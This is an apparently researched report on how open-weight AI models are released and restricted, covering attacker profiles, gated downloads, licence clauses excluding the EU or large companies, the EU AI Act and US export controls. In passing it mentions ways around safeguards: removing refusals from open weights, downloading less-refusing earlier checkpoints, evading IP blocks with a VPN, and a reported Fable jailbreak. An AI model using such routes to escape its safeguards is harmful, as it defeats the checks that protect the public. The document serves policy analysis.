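Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. One hypothetical attacker is a radicalised microbiology researcher who works alone and has access to a shared university laboratory, several months, and little money or experience with AI. This person already knows the science, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps trained biologists with planning. Another is a criminal group of five with rented equipment, moderate funds and little knowledge of its targets. A better test for this group would measure whether the model speeds up research on a target over several sessions. A company that called both attackers "moderately capable" might run the same test for each and miss what each would gain from the model.

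These profiles need some adjustment for open weights. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done the work themselves. Zhang's microbiologist may be a beginner with AI but could still download such a model. A developer that tests only what the microbiologist could do with the original model would underestimate the risk.

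Tse and colleagues then sort models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after outsiders alter it. They should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. Tse and colleagues also want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one, because developers will have fewer ways to respond.

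The framework, which Z.AI helped to write, uses the company's own GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release. According to the framework, vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.AI widened access, and Z.AI published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Copies of the weights are now as impossible to recall as if Z.AI had released the model in a single day.

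Toh and Jain want to keep the weights of the most capable models off the public internet and have regulators or independent bodies decide who may use those models, with identity checks and records of use. Less capable models could still circulate freely. These restrictions would preserve the controls in the table above but prevent much of the independent research and private use that open weights allow.

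Either approach requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is, and the tests are better at detecting danger than at ruling it out. Zhang notes that Anthropic, after extensive evaluation, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could release that model and keep monitoring its use. If an open-weight developer is equally unsure and later finds that its model belonged in the red zone, the only measures Tse and colleagues can offer are outside the developer's control, such as action by the sites that host copies and stronger defences in the rest of society.

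## How recipients are chosen, from vetted applicants to open download

A developer can let anyone download its weights, ask people to fill in a form first, judge applicants one by one, or share the weights only with chosen customers, cloud companies and evaluators. These routes differ in what recipients must supply and whether anyone checks it.

### Anonymous download

People can download ungated weights without giving a name or accepting terms on a form. The developer decides once, when it publishes the files, to give everyone access.

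Meta appears to have used this route for Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it released in August 2026. The download instructions in Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, one of the model's pages on Hugging Face, include no login or request for access. The standard Apache 2.0 software licence allows people to use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. The smallest version is 16.8 gigabytes and fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so hardware requirements exclude far fewer people than they do for Kimi K3.

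Since Meta could not choose who would receive Glimmer, it had to consider what anyone might do with the model. Its safety team rated the risk as "moderate or lower" for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For the chemical and biological rating, the team tested Glimmer's scientific knowledge and its ability to troubleshoot laboratory work. It inferred the cyberattack and loss-of-control ratings because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings. Glimmer scored 41.5%, 52.3% and 37.0% on three of the science tests, while Kimi K3, which Meta included for context, scored 58.9%, 59.6% and 48.0%. Glimmer looks fairly harmless beside K3, but K3 had been public for only two weeks, so the comparison relies on the kind of moving baseline that Tse and colleagues warned about, although Gemma 4 31B, a Google model of Glimmer's size,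 also scored higher than Glimmer on all three tests.

Some anonymous releases don't depend on a hosting site. In comments to NTIA in 2024, Hugging Face gave the example of xAI, which released its Grok model by posting a torrent link on the social network X. Hugging Face pointed out that a developer can't update the information attached to a torrent, and that downloaders have to trust whoever shares the files. A hosting site can add a warning to a model's page, restrict access to the model or remove it.

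### How Hugging Face's gate works

Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes how a developer can require people to request access to its weights. New models are ungated by default, so the developer must turn on access requests in the model's settings. Anyone who wants the files must then log in to a Hugging Face account and open the model's page in a browser, where they are asked to share their username and email address with the developer.

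The developer can also write its own terms and add questions, with text boxes, dates, tick-boxes, a list of countries or a menu of other options. In Hugging Face's example, applicants give their company, country and intended use, and promise to use the model only for non-commercial purposes.

By default, approval is automatic, and applicants get access as soon as they submit the form. Under manual approval, they get access only after the developer accepts their request. To download the files with a script, an approved user must supply a token, a kind of password that links the download to their account.

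The developer can export a list of everyone who has requested access, with each person's username, display name, email address, time of request and current status. The instructions mention no check on applicants' answers, and automatic approval would admit someone who invented an employer or chose the wrong country. Hugging Face grants access only to individual users, not to organisations. If an applicant names a well-known laboratory, the developer is approving a person who claims to work there, and the laboratory may not know about it.

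Hugging Face lets developers block users in the European Union from downloading models whose terms prohibit distribution there. Llama 4's terms, for example, exclude users based in the EU. The site estimates a visitor's location from their IP address, which people can disguise with a virtual private network, a service that routes their traffic through another place. The block works only on gated models, so a developer can't add it to an anonymous download.

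On Hugging Face, a developer can reject a user at any time, without notice, even after approving the request. The rejected user loses access to the files on the site and can't apply again. Hugging Face says that developers have "complete control over model access", but they can't control copies that people have already saved.

Developers can add their own stricter checks. A demonstration form, Hugging Face's *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, requires a certificate in research training from the provider CITI and includes a field for a link to verify it. The developer could follow the link and compare the name on the certificate with the name on the account. It could also screen people on its own website and use a script to approve those who pass. According to Hugging Face, Meta took requests on its own website when it first released Llama 2. A developer can also sell access this way, taking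 payment outside Hugging Face.

Paying customers of Hugging Face can also put several models behind a single gate. Anyone the developer approves for one model then gets access to all of them, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. This saves work for developers and applicants, but a developer that groups models carelessly could give its most dangerous model to someone it had considered only for the weakest.

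### The Apertus gate

A gate can be useful even if the developer doesn't intend to turn anyone away. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the release of Apertus 1.5, a pair of models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL led the project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The models have an Apache 2.0 licence and are behind a gate on Hugging Face. Xu and colleagues say the gate is meant to record that each recipient has accepted the acceptable-use policy and to help get updates to organisations that deploy the models.

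The Apertus team can't update other people's copies, but it can use the contact list to tell the people on it that a corrected version exists. The list will be incomplete because Apache 2.0 allows recipients to pass the models on, and someone who gets Apertus from a colleague won't have accepted the policy through the gate.

Besides the two finished models, the Apertus team published versions from earlier stages of training, under the same licence and gating, so that researchers could see how the models' behaviour changed. Some of these versions predate the training that taught the models to refuse most doubtful requests. On a test made up largely of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the smaller model refused 3.6% after its first round of instruction training and 81.5% after later training on preferred behaviour. These figures suggest that someone who wants an Apertus model with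 fewer refusals can download an earlier version, though they don't measure how either version responds to dangerous requests.

Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against deliberate misuse is the models' limited capability, and they don't rely on refusals to prevent it. A gate that mostly keeps records is reasonable for such models, but it would be much less adequate for a model that could seriously help an attacker.

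### Judging applicants one by one

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved. Someone leaked the weights within about a week, so applicants whom Meta turned down could look for the leaked copy.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people a developer approves. If each of n recipients has the same independent probability p of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is about 1.5% with 15 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Better vetting that halved p would still leave about a 39% chance with 1,000 recipients. These probabilities are invented, and real recipients differ in how careful and trustworthy they are, but the calculation shows why a developer can't expect vetting alone to keep weights private when sharing them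 with a large research community.

Meta continued to require its approval for access to later Llama models. Intel's software guide *How to Enable Hugging Face* says Llama 2 applicants should expect an approval email within one working day, which leaves little time to contact an employer or examine a research plan.

In September 2025, OSAI Index's *Llama 4*, part of a project that rates the openness of AI models, reported that anyone who wanted Llama 4's weights had to sign Meta's licence and provide "a large amount of personal information". Muse Glimmer's download instructions include neither requirement. Competition may help to explain the change, since forms and refusals give developers a reason to try a competitor's model. Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay on the day of Glimmer's release calling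 for American open models to be the best in the world. It also reports that he saw them as critical to challenging Chinese models such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Users' complaints give some idea of how manual approval works for applicants. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, someone had obtained access through Meta's website but not through Hugging Face. Another user replied that Hugging Face doesn't normally intervene and that Meta's employees make the decisions. If that unofficial account is right, Meta gave the same person two different answers, though it may have had a reason that neither user knew about.

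Refused applicants may learn very little about the reason. Hugging Face lets developers give a reason of up to 200 characters but doesn't require one. In *Cannot download models*, a user who tried to download Llama 3.1 received an error message saying only that the model's authors had rejected the request. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, another refused applicant, hallowheart, wanted Meta's SAM 3 for non-commercial robotics research at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China. They agreed to follow the licence and asked whether Meta needed more information. The post gives no reason for the refusal, which could have been due to the university, the country or a mistake on the form.

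These complaints show that a developer can exclude someone without explaining its criteria to that person or to the public. They don't measure how often Meta refuses people, since successful applicants have little reason to post. An applicant may also find another source. One participant in the Llama 3.1 thread said there were ways to download such models without permission, but advised the user to get permission.

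In its comments to NTIA, Hugging Face suggested that an independent organisation, rather than the developer, could grant access for specific, well-motivated research projects. It argued that this could give a wide range of researchers access to a model without giving it to a large number of people. Its example, an access form for BigScience's training data, shows how such a process might work but not how well it would protect weights. An independent body would have less reason than the developer to turn away critics, but it would face the same risk of leaks, since that depends on what recipients do after they get access.

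### Private customers and cloud hosts

A developer can also send weights directly to a customer without publishing them. A contract can identify the customer, limit its use of the files, and require it to secure them and delete them when the contract ends. The developer can refuse to sign. If the customer breaks the contract, the developer can sue, but a court may not find every copy.

A contract with one company may also give many people access to the weights. Any employee who can read the files might be able to copy them, so n in the calculation above should be the number of people with access rather than the number of contracts. A developer with ten customers could have hundreds of people who could leak the weights. Customers can reduce this number by keeping the weights on a few closely controlled machines, which the contract could require.

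Cloud companies can download an open-weight model's public files themselves, and the developer then uses the licence to decide who may sell access to the model. Meta did this with Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-weight model described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business that earns more than $20 million over twelve months, counting its affiliates, must notify Meta and sign a separate licence before it sells access through a programming interface. Independent developers, academic researchers and young start-ups can use the model for free.

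Moonshot AI set the same threshold for K3. DeepSeek sets no such limit. According to Financial Express, DeepSeek uses permissive licences such as MIT, which let cloud companies sell access whatever their revenue.

A large host that ignored Meta's terms would be easier to find than a private user who did so, because it has to advertise to attract customers. But even when a host cooperates, the developer may not know how well its model is running. In September 2026 Xu and colleagues on the Apertus team tested their 70-billion-weight model at five outside providers and on their own system. For replies of the same length, the average wait ranged from 1.9 to 4.3 seconds. The team also wanted to compare the quality of the answers, but most of its tests needed an interface that several providers didn't offer, and request limits slowed the other tests. The team could therefore say which provider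 was fastest in a single test, but not whether all of them gave equally good answers.

### Evaluators and governments

Developers sometimes give weights to a small group before release to find problems. About 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested whether the Apertus 1.5 weights were ready for use one month before their release. One of the organisations, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model sometimes requested information from an outside program and then made up the reply. OnPrem.ai traced the fault to a wrong setting and confirmed that the next version fixed it. It also compressed the model to run on a single graphics chip with 96 gigabytes of memory.

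The Apertus team also gave outside safety evaluators early access, including to versions from which it had removed the refusals, to see what the models could do without them. The team ran its own tests too, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, and could block the release. Xu and colleagues did not publish the criteria for these tests because the criteria could help someone misuse a model. They offer the report on request, so the developer also has to decide who may read the results.

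The choice of evaluators matters most when a model might be too dangerous to publish. If the developer cancels the release because of the test results, the evaluators may hold the only copies outside the company, and a leak would make the weights available anyway. Developers can avoid this risk by letting evaluators work on a hosted model, with the deeper access that Charnock and colleagues propose. But evaluators who test how a model runs on their own equipment would still need the weights.

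A government can receive weights as an evaluator or as a customer. It may want to run the model on a closed network, for example to work with secret information. The developer would then know only what the two had agreed to share about how the government used the model.

The table compares what the developer can do under each route. "Recall" means getting a recipient to give up a copy, not just blocking another download.

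| Route | Identity check | Can the developer refuse a recipient? | Can the developer recall a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous download | None | No | No |
| Gated download, automatic approval | An account and email address; nobody has to check the other answers | Not before access opens; it can block the account afterwards | No |
| Gated download, manual approval | Whatever the developer chooses to check | Yes | No, unless the terms require deletion and the recipient complies |
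| Private contract with a customer | The developer can identify the organisation that signs, but may not know every employee with access | Yes | Only if the contract requires deletion and the customer complies |
| Cloud host using public weights | The developer can identify a host that needs a separate licence | It can refuse permission to sell access, but not the file | No; it can only withdraw permission under the terms of the licence |
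| Evaluator or government | The developer normally knows the organisation | Yes | Only if the agreement requires deletion and the recipient complies |

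## How licences exclude countries and companies

A developer that offers its weights to the public can still use the licence to exclude people, without knowing who they are or waiting for them to apply. Those people may be able to download the files, but they have no permission to use them. Meta and the Chinese company Tencent have both excluded the European Union in this way. Meta's clause applies to people and companies based in the EU, while Tencent's applies to anyone who uses the model there.

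### The Llama and Hunyuan clauses

The main licence for Llama 4 lets people use, copy, change and distribute the models. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds those rights for multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Multimodal models handle more than one kind of material, such as text and images. The exclusion does not apply to "end users of a product or service" that incorporates such a model.

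A person's domicile is roughly their permanent home, and a company's principal place of business is usually where its managers run it. Someone whose permanent home is in the United States therefore keeps their rights under the licence while visiting Rome, and a company run from Germany can't gain those rights by renting an office in Boston.

Meta used the same clause for Llama 3.2 and 3.3, but it did not apply to text-only models. ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether the clause covered Llama 3.3 70B, and Meta's team replied that the model was text only. Llama 4 gave Europeans no text-only alternative, because both released models, Scout and Maverick, can process images.

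Tencent (2025) excluded more places and more uses in its licence for the image generator HunyuanImage 3.0. The licence defines its "Territory" as the whole world except the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Recipients may use, change and pass on the model only within the Territory. They also may not use or display its output outside the Territory, so a designer who makes a picture with the model in New York may not show it in London. Tencent also states in the licence that it claims no rights in the pictures people generate, so the ban on showing them seems to rest on the designer's agreement to the terms. It would be hard to apply the ban to a Londoner who received the picture and never accepted those terms.

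Tencent's terms also cover derivatives of HunyuanImage, which include altered versions and any new model trained on its output to perform similarly. People who receive the model inside a finished product are exempt from the rules on distribution, but not from the ban on use outside the Territory.

### One example under both licences

Suppose a French company owns a subsidiary in the United States, and both want to use Llama 4 and HunyuanImage 3.0. An unrelated American company builds the same models into a design app. It has a customer in France and employs an American engineer who works in Paris. The table shows what each party may do.

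| Who | Llama 4 | HunyuanImage 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| French company | No right to run or change the weights; may use a finished product that contains them | No use in France, though its staff could apparently use the model in the United States |
| Its American subsidiary | May use the model and sell products that contain it, but the French parent may not help to develop or distribute them | May use the model in the United States, but may not send it or its output to France |
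| French customer of the American app | May use the app | May not use the app or its pictures in France |
| American engineer in Paris | May use the model for her American employer; may use it for her own projects only if her domicile is outside the EU | May not use the model in Paris, whoever employs her |

Most of the Llama column follows Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, which covers nearly identical cases. These answers are Meta's interpretation of its clause, and a court could interpret it differently. Meta would have trouble suing someone who had followed its published advice, though. Tencent's licence comes with no such examples, so the Tencent column is based only on the licence's wording.

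Meta lets an American subsidiary of a European company use the models, but the European side of the group has to stay out of the development work. An American company may assign the same work to staff in its Paris office. Permission therefore depends on where the employer has its headquarters rather than where the engineer works.

The French customer's position is less certain if the American company sells access to the model through a programming interface. A French start-up that builds an app on that interface seems to be an end user, because it uses a service that incorporates Llama 4. But it is also developing a product, which Meta says EU companies may not do with the multimodal models. Meta's answers don't address this case. Under Tencent's licence, the start-up clearly has no permission in France, since the terms cover hosted services as well as downloaded copies.

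The engineer in Paris might try to get around Tencent's clause by running HunyuanImage on a server in Virginia, which would keep the weights inside the Territory. But she would type her requests and look at the pictures in France, so the ban on using output outside the Territory would probably apply to her. If she flew home and did the same work there, she would have permission, as long as she didn't bring the pictures back to Paris.

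### The EU block on Hugging Face

Developers can back up clauses like these with Hugging Face's IP-based block on EU users, which they turn on by adding one line to the information at the top of the model's page. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that when Meta released Llama 3.2, the pages for the multimodal versions carried a notice saying that Meta had disallowed access in the EU.

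The block is a poor match for Meta's clause, because an IP address roughly indicates where a computer is, not where its owner is domiciled. The American company's engineer has a right to use Llama 4 in Paris, but the block would stop her downloading it there. An employee of the French company could download it on a trip to New York despite having no right to use it.

Tencent's clause also depends on location, so Hugging Face's block would suit it better, but the block covers only EU countries. To keep out people in the United Kingdom and South Korea, Tencent would have to ask applicants for their country and approve requests by hand, or use another system.

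A developer can also use the block without a matching restriction in the licence. Hugging Face's example combines the block with the permissive MIT licence. If a developer copied that example, a person in Canada could download the model and lawfully send it to a friend in Spain.

### Why developers exclude the EU

Meta announced in July 2024, two months before it released Llama 3.2, that it would not release its multimodal models in the European Union. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, the company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It still planned to release the models in the United Kingdom.

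The restriction followed a dispute over training data. In May 2024 Meta had said it would train models on public posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram. According to *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, data-protection authorities in eleven EU countries, including Ireland, objected, and Meta delayed collecting the data from EU users. British data-protection law is nearly identical to the EU's, which suggests Meta was worried less about the text of the law than about how European regulators would apply it. That would fit its use of the word "unpredictable".

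The exclusion that Meta finally adopted does little to resolve a dispute over data. If Meta had trained a model on Europeans' photos without a proper legal basis, refusing to license that model to a French start-up would not undo the training. The plan as first reported would also have stopped companies outside the EU from delivering products based on the models to European customers, but Meta's published clause allows this. Europeans can therefore use the models in American products but can't build their own products with them. The exclusion reduces Meta's direct dealings with European developers. It also gives those developers a reason to complain to their governments about regulation, though Meta has not given that as its purpose.

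Tencent's licence excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea without giving a reason. The EU and South Korea have passed broad AI laws, but the United Kingdom has not. All three have strict data-protection laws, but so do other countries that the licence covers. Tencent may have wanted to avoid places where its lawyers saw a risk they had not yet assessed.

The Chinese company Huawei also excluded the EU, but not the United Kingdom or South Korea, when it began publishing its openPangu language models in 2025. Under the openPangu licence, users promise not to download, run, modify or otherwise use the models within the EU, directly or indirectly. Because the ban covers indirect use, a French customer probably could not use an American app built on an openPangu model, although Meta's clause protects such customers. An American engineer could not use an openPangu model in Paris either.

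### Newer licences from Meta and Tencent

Meta and Tencent have since released models on terms more favourable to Europeans. Meta's August release, Muse Glimmer, is multimodal (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Meta would have withheld a multimodal Llama model from EU developers, but Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence grants rights worldwide.

Muse Spark Open, which followed in October, is also multimodal but uses Meta's own Muse Model License. Meta describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms", and neither its announcement nor Financial Express's account mentions a country exclusion. Meta lists Nebius, a cloud company headquartered in Amsterdam, among the companies that offered access to the model from the first day. Nebius would have had no right to host a multimodal model under the Llama 4 clause. However, it may have a separate agreement with Meta, so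 its listing is only weak evidence about what the standard licence allows.

Tencent published *Hy3 preview*, an early version of its Hy3 language model, in April 2026 under the Tencent Hy Community License Agreement. It released the finished model, *Hy3*, in July under Apache 2.0. On the finished model's discussion page, a user in the EU thanked Tencent for listening to feedback and "removing the EU license blocks". Another user asked what the licence had said before and was told that people basically couldn't use the model in the EU at all. The reply linked to the licence of a Tencent translation model as an example.

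Tencent (2026) presents the new licence as a sign of its commitment to openness. It is also promoting Hy3 in South Korea, which its HunyuanImage licence excludes, through a partnership with Cafe24, a local company that makes software for online shops. Tencent's announcement doesn't mention the earlier exclusions or explain why the company dropped them for Hy3. The users' thanks suggest that complaints played a part, but Tencent may also have wanted customers in the excluded countries. It says Hy3 became the most used model on OpenRouter within a week of its launch.

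The change applies only to Hy3. A British company that wants to use HunyuanImage 3.0 must still check that model's licence, and anyone who downloaded the Hy3 preview in April received it under the older terms. The licence for a developer's latest release therefore does not reliably show what people may do with its earlier models.

### Limits by company size

Licences can also exclude companies for being large. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company that had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4's release receives no rights until Meta grants it a separate licence, which Meta may refuse for any reason. Only a few companies, such as Google and Apple, have that many users, so Meta could exclude its main rivals without naming them.

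Meta counts a company's users together with those of its affiliates. Users include people who visit their websites, use their software or own their devices. The American subsidiary in the example above would therefore have to add its French parent's users to its own. The limit doesn't apply to anyone who receives Llama as part of a finished product, so even Google could buy software that contains the model without asking Meta.

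Tencent's limit for HunyuanImage 3.0 works the same way but starts at 100 million monthly users, so it would also apply to many large shopping and streaming services. Both companies count users only in the month before the model's release. A start-up that later grows past the limit keeps its rights to that version but may be unable to use the next one.

Moonshot AI and Meta's newer licence count revenue instead, and they keep counting. The table compares the four limits.

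| Model | Who is over the limit | When the developer measures it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | More than 700 million monthly users, including affiliates | The month before release | Get a licence from Meta before any use |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | More than 100 million monthly users | The month before release | Get a licence from Tencent before any use |
| Kimi K3 | A business that sells access to models, with group revenue above $20 million | Any twelve consecutive months | Sign an agreement with Moonshot AI before commercial use |
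| Muse Spark Open | Revenue above $20 million, including affiliates | The previous twelve months | Notify Meta and sign an agreement before selling access |

The revenue limits are far lower, but they restrict fewer activities, so a car maker with billions in revenue can run Kimi K3 for its own staff without an agreement. Financial Express explains Meta's threshold as a way to stop cloud competitors from profiting freely from Meta's research spending. That reason would apply to Moonshot AI too, because a cloud company that didn't pay to train a model can charge less for access than the developer does.

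Some clauses exclude companies because of what they do. Tencent forbids anyone to use HunyuanImage or its output to improve a competing AI model, and it ends the licence of anyone who sues it claiming that the model infringes their rights. Meta similarly banned using Llama 2 and Llama 3 to train other models. Since Llama 3.1 it has allowed this, but a company that distributes the new model must begin the new model's name with "Llama".

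Meta also considers exceptions. In its FAQ, it invites researchers, universities, government agencies and others to write in if the licence or acceptable-use policy prohibits what they want to do, and says it decides case by case. The rule that excludes a company with 800 million users is public, but Meta and the company can keep any exception private. The same is true of Tencent, which also reserves the decision to itself.

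### What exclusion does under EU law

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is its provider. The provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on who counts as a provider, but the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

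According to the guidelines, a developer outside the EU can become a provider without selling anything there. If an American company builds the developer's model into a product and sells the product in France, the developer is normally the provider of the model. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its use in products meant for the EU market. If another company brings the model into the EU anyway, that company becomes the provider.

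The second company could then have to summarise training data it had never seen and document the design of a model it had not built. It would probably also be breaking the developer's licence.

Tencent's terms for HunyuanImage 3.0 seem to meet the Commission's test. The licence states at the top, in capital letters, that it does not apply in the EU, and it forbids recipients to use or distribute the model there in any form. Huawei's openPangu licence looks similar, because recipients promise not to use the model in the EU, even indirectly.

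Meta's clause for Llama 4 looks much less likely to succeed. Meta withholds the multimodal models from European developers but tells companies elsewhere that they may sell products containing them in the EU. Under the guidelines, a developer should close this route into the market. On this reading, Meta remains the provider of Llama 4 even though its clause keeps most European companies from working with the weights. Providers' duties took effect in August 2025, four months after Llama 4's release, and the Act as adopted gave developers of models released before then until August 2027 to comply.

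A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence has fewer duties. It doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies, and a provider outside the EU doesn't have to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely.

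The Commission's list of restrictions that disqualify a licence includes limiting use to research or non-commercial purposes, setting limits based on a company's number of users, and requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The guidelines allow proportionate terms that address serious risks to safety or fundamental rights. Llama 4 appears to fail because of its 700-million-user limit, and Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open appear to fail because large hosts need a separate agreement. Meta could therefore be responsible for Llama 4 in the EU, because its exclusion is only partial, and also be denied the lighter duties because of its licence.

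This relief doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, even if their licence is permissive. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, so by the earlier rule of thumb, 6 × N × D, its main training run would cross that line at about 16 trillion tokens of data. Hy3 uses 21 billion and would cross it at about 79 trillion. If Tencent trained Hy3 on less than that, the change to Apache 2.0 may have reduced its duties in the EU. But by dropping the exclusion, it also took on the duties that remain, including the summary of training data.

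### The dispute over the name "open source"

Since Llama 2 in 2023, the Open Source Initiative has objected to Meta calling its Llama models "open source", because the licences restrict who can use the models and for what. Under the Initiative's criteria, Llama 4's EU exclusion, user limit and list of banned uses would each disqualify it. Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage fails for the same reasons.

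When the Open Source Initiative published its definition of open-source AI in 2024, Meta responded that there was no single definition and that older ones didn't fit the complexity of modern models. In its FAQ, Meta doesn't answer yes or no to the question of whether Llama models are open source, but calls the terms a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access with protection against misuse.

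The point about complexity has some force for training data, which has no close equivalent in ordinary software. It has less force against the Initiative's complaint about the licence, because a ban on users in a particular country works in much the same way for a language model as for a word processor. The argument about misuse could justify forbidding people to use Llama for weapons or fraud, but it doesn't explain why companies with more than 700 million users need Meta's permission, or why the licence excludes developers in France but not in Switzerland.

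Meta paid to train the models, and it could defend those terms as a way to avoid supplying its largest competitors or taking on legal risks that it can't predict. The Initiative objects to the name "open source" because it leads people to expect that they can use a model without checking whether the licence excludes their country or employer. It doesn't deny that a company may set such terms.

Developers now have a financial reason to call their models "open source", because the AI Act attaches lighter duties to the term. Tencent announced in April that it had decided to "open-source" the Hy3 preview, although the preview had its own restrictive licence. In October Meta called Muse Spark Open "open-weight", which is consistent with the $20 million condition. Glimmer and the finished version of Hy3 have a licence that the Initiative approves for software, but the Initiative's definition of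 open-source AI also requires the training code and a description of the data.

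## What export controls reach and what they leave out

A developer's licence binds only the people who accept it, but a government can forbid a transfer that the developer and the recipient both want. In the United States, the Commerce Department does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which specify the items that companies need a government licence to send to foreign countries or people. These regulations fit a file of weights fairly well, but they are harder to apply to weights that anyone can download and to models that people use without receiving the weights.

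### The exclusion for published software

The regulations cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods, and an export can take place without anything crossing a border. If an American company gives controlled technology to an engineer in California who is a Brazilian citizen on a temporary visa, the law may treat this as an export to Brazil. Lawyers call it a deemed export. Letting that engineer handle a controlled model's weights would probably count as one, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

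Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes software and technology that is already available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Harvard Law Review connects this exclusion with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech and access to information. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) gives a practical reason for not restricting open-weight models: nobody can contain their distribution once they are public.

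The exclusion for published weights can make a public release legally simpler than a private one. Suppose the US government wants to keep an American company's weights out of China. If the company sends them to a laboratory in Shanghai, it has exported them and may need a licence. But if it posts them for anyone to download, they fall outside the regulations, even though the laboratory can download them too.

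It is harder to tell whether a release counts as published when the developer limits who can receive it. Muse Glimmer, which has an Apache 2.0 licence and no access gate, looks clearly published. But Meta could refuse requests for Llama 4, and the model's licence withheld rights from Europeans, so Commerce could argue that the public never had unrestricted access to it. A developer that screens recipients to reduce risk might then face export rules that a developer with no screening avoids.

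### The 2025 rule on closed weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and some model weights. The rule created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. By this estimate, Kimi K3 would cross the US threshold at about 160 trillion training tokens, and a model that uses one trillion weights for each token would cross it at about 17 trillion.

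*The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule covered only a narrow class of models because it excluded published weights. It would have affected a company that wanted to send closed weights to a foreign customer or install them in a data centre abroad. But the company could have avoided the rule by publishing the weights, which would have spread them much further than the transfer Commerce wanted to control.

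Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, before developers had to comply with it. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Reddie wrote in June 2026 that Commerce was not currently enforcing 4E091. The accounts may differ because an announcement doesn't by itself remove text from the regulations. On either account, Commerce was not requiring licences under 4E091. It could still send a single company a letter requiring a licence, as it did in June 2026.

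### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that the company needed a licence before it could make Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had released both models days earlier. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

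Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company, in confidence and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments, as it normally would for a new rule. It had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Commerce had relied partly on section 744.22 of the regulations, which covers exports that might help military intelligence services in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review finds this odd because the order applied to any organisation incorporated outside the United States and any person who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, so it barred a Canadian hospital as well as a Russian spy agency. Commerce also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made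 possible.

The order even applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies were born abroad. That probably overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order didn't cover.

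Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak for Fable that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority for the order was plausible but the facts were unclear. He wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. Graylin and Rosenwasser, however, reported on 1 July that it had since extended restrictions to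 OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

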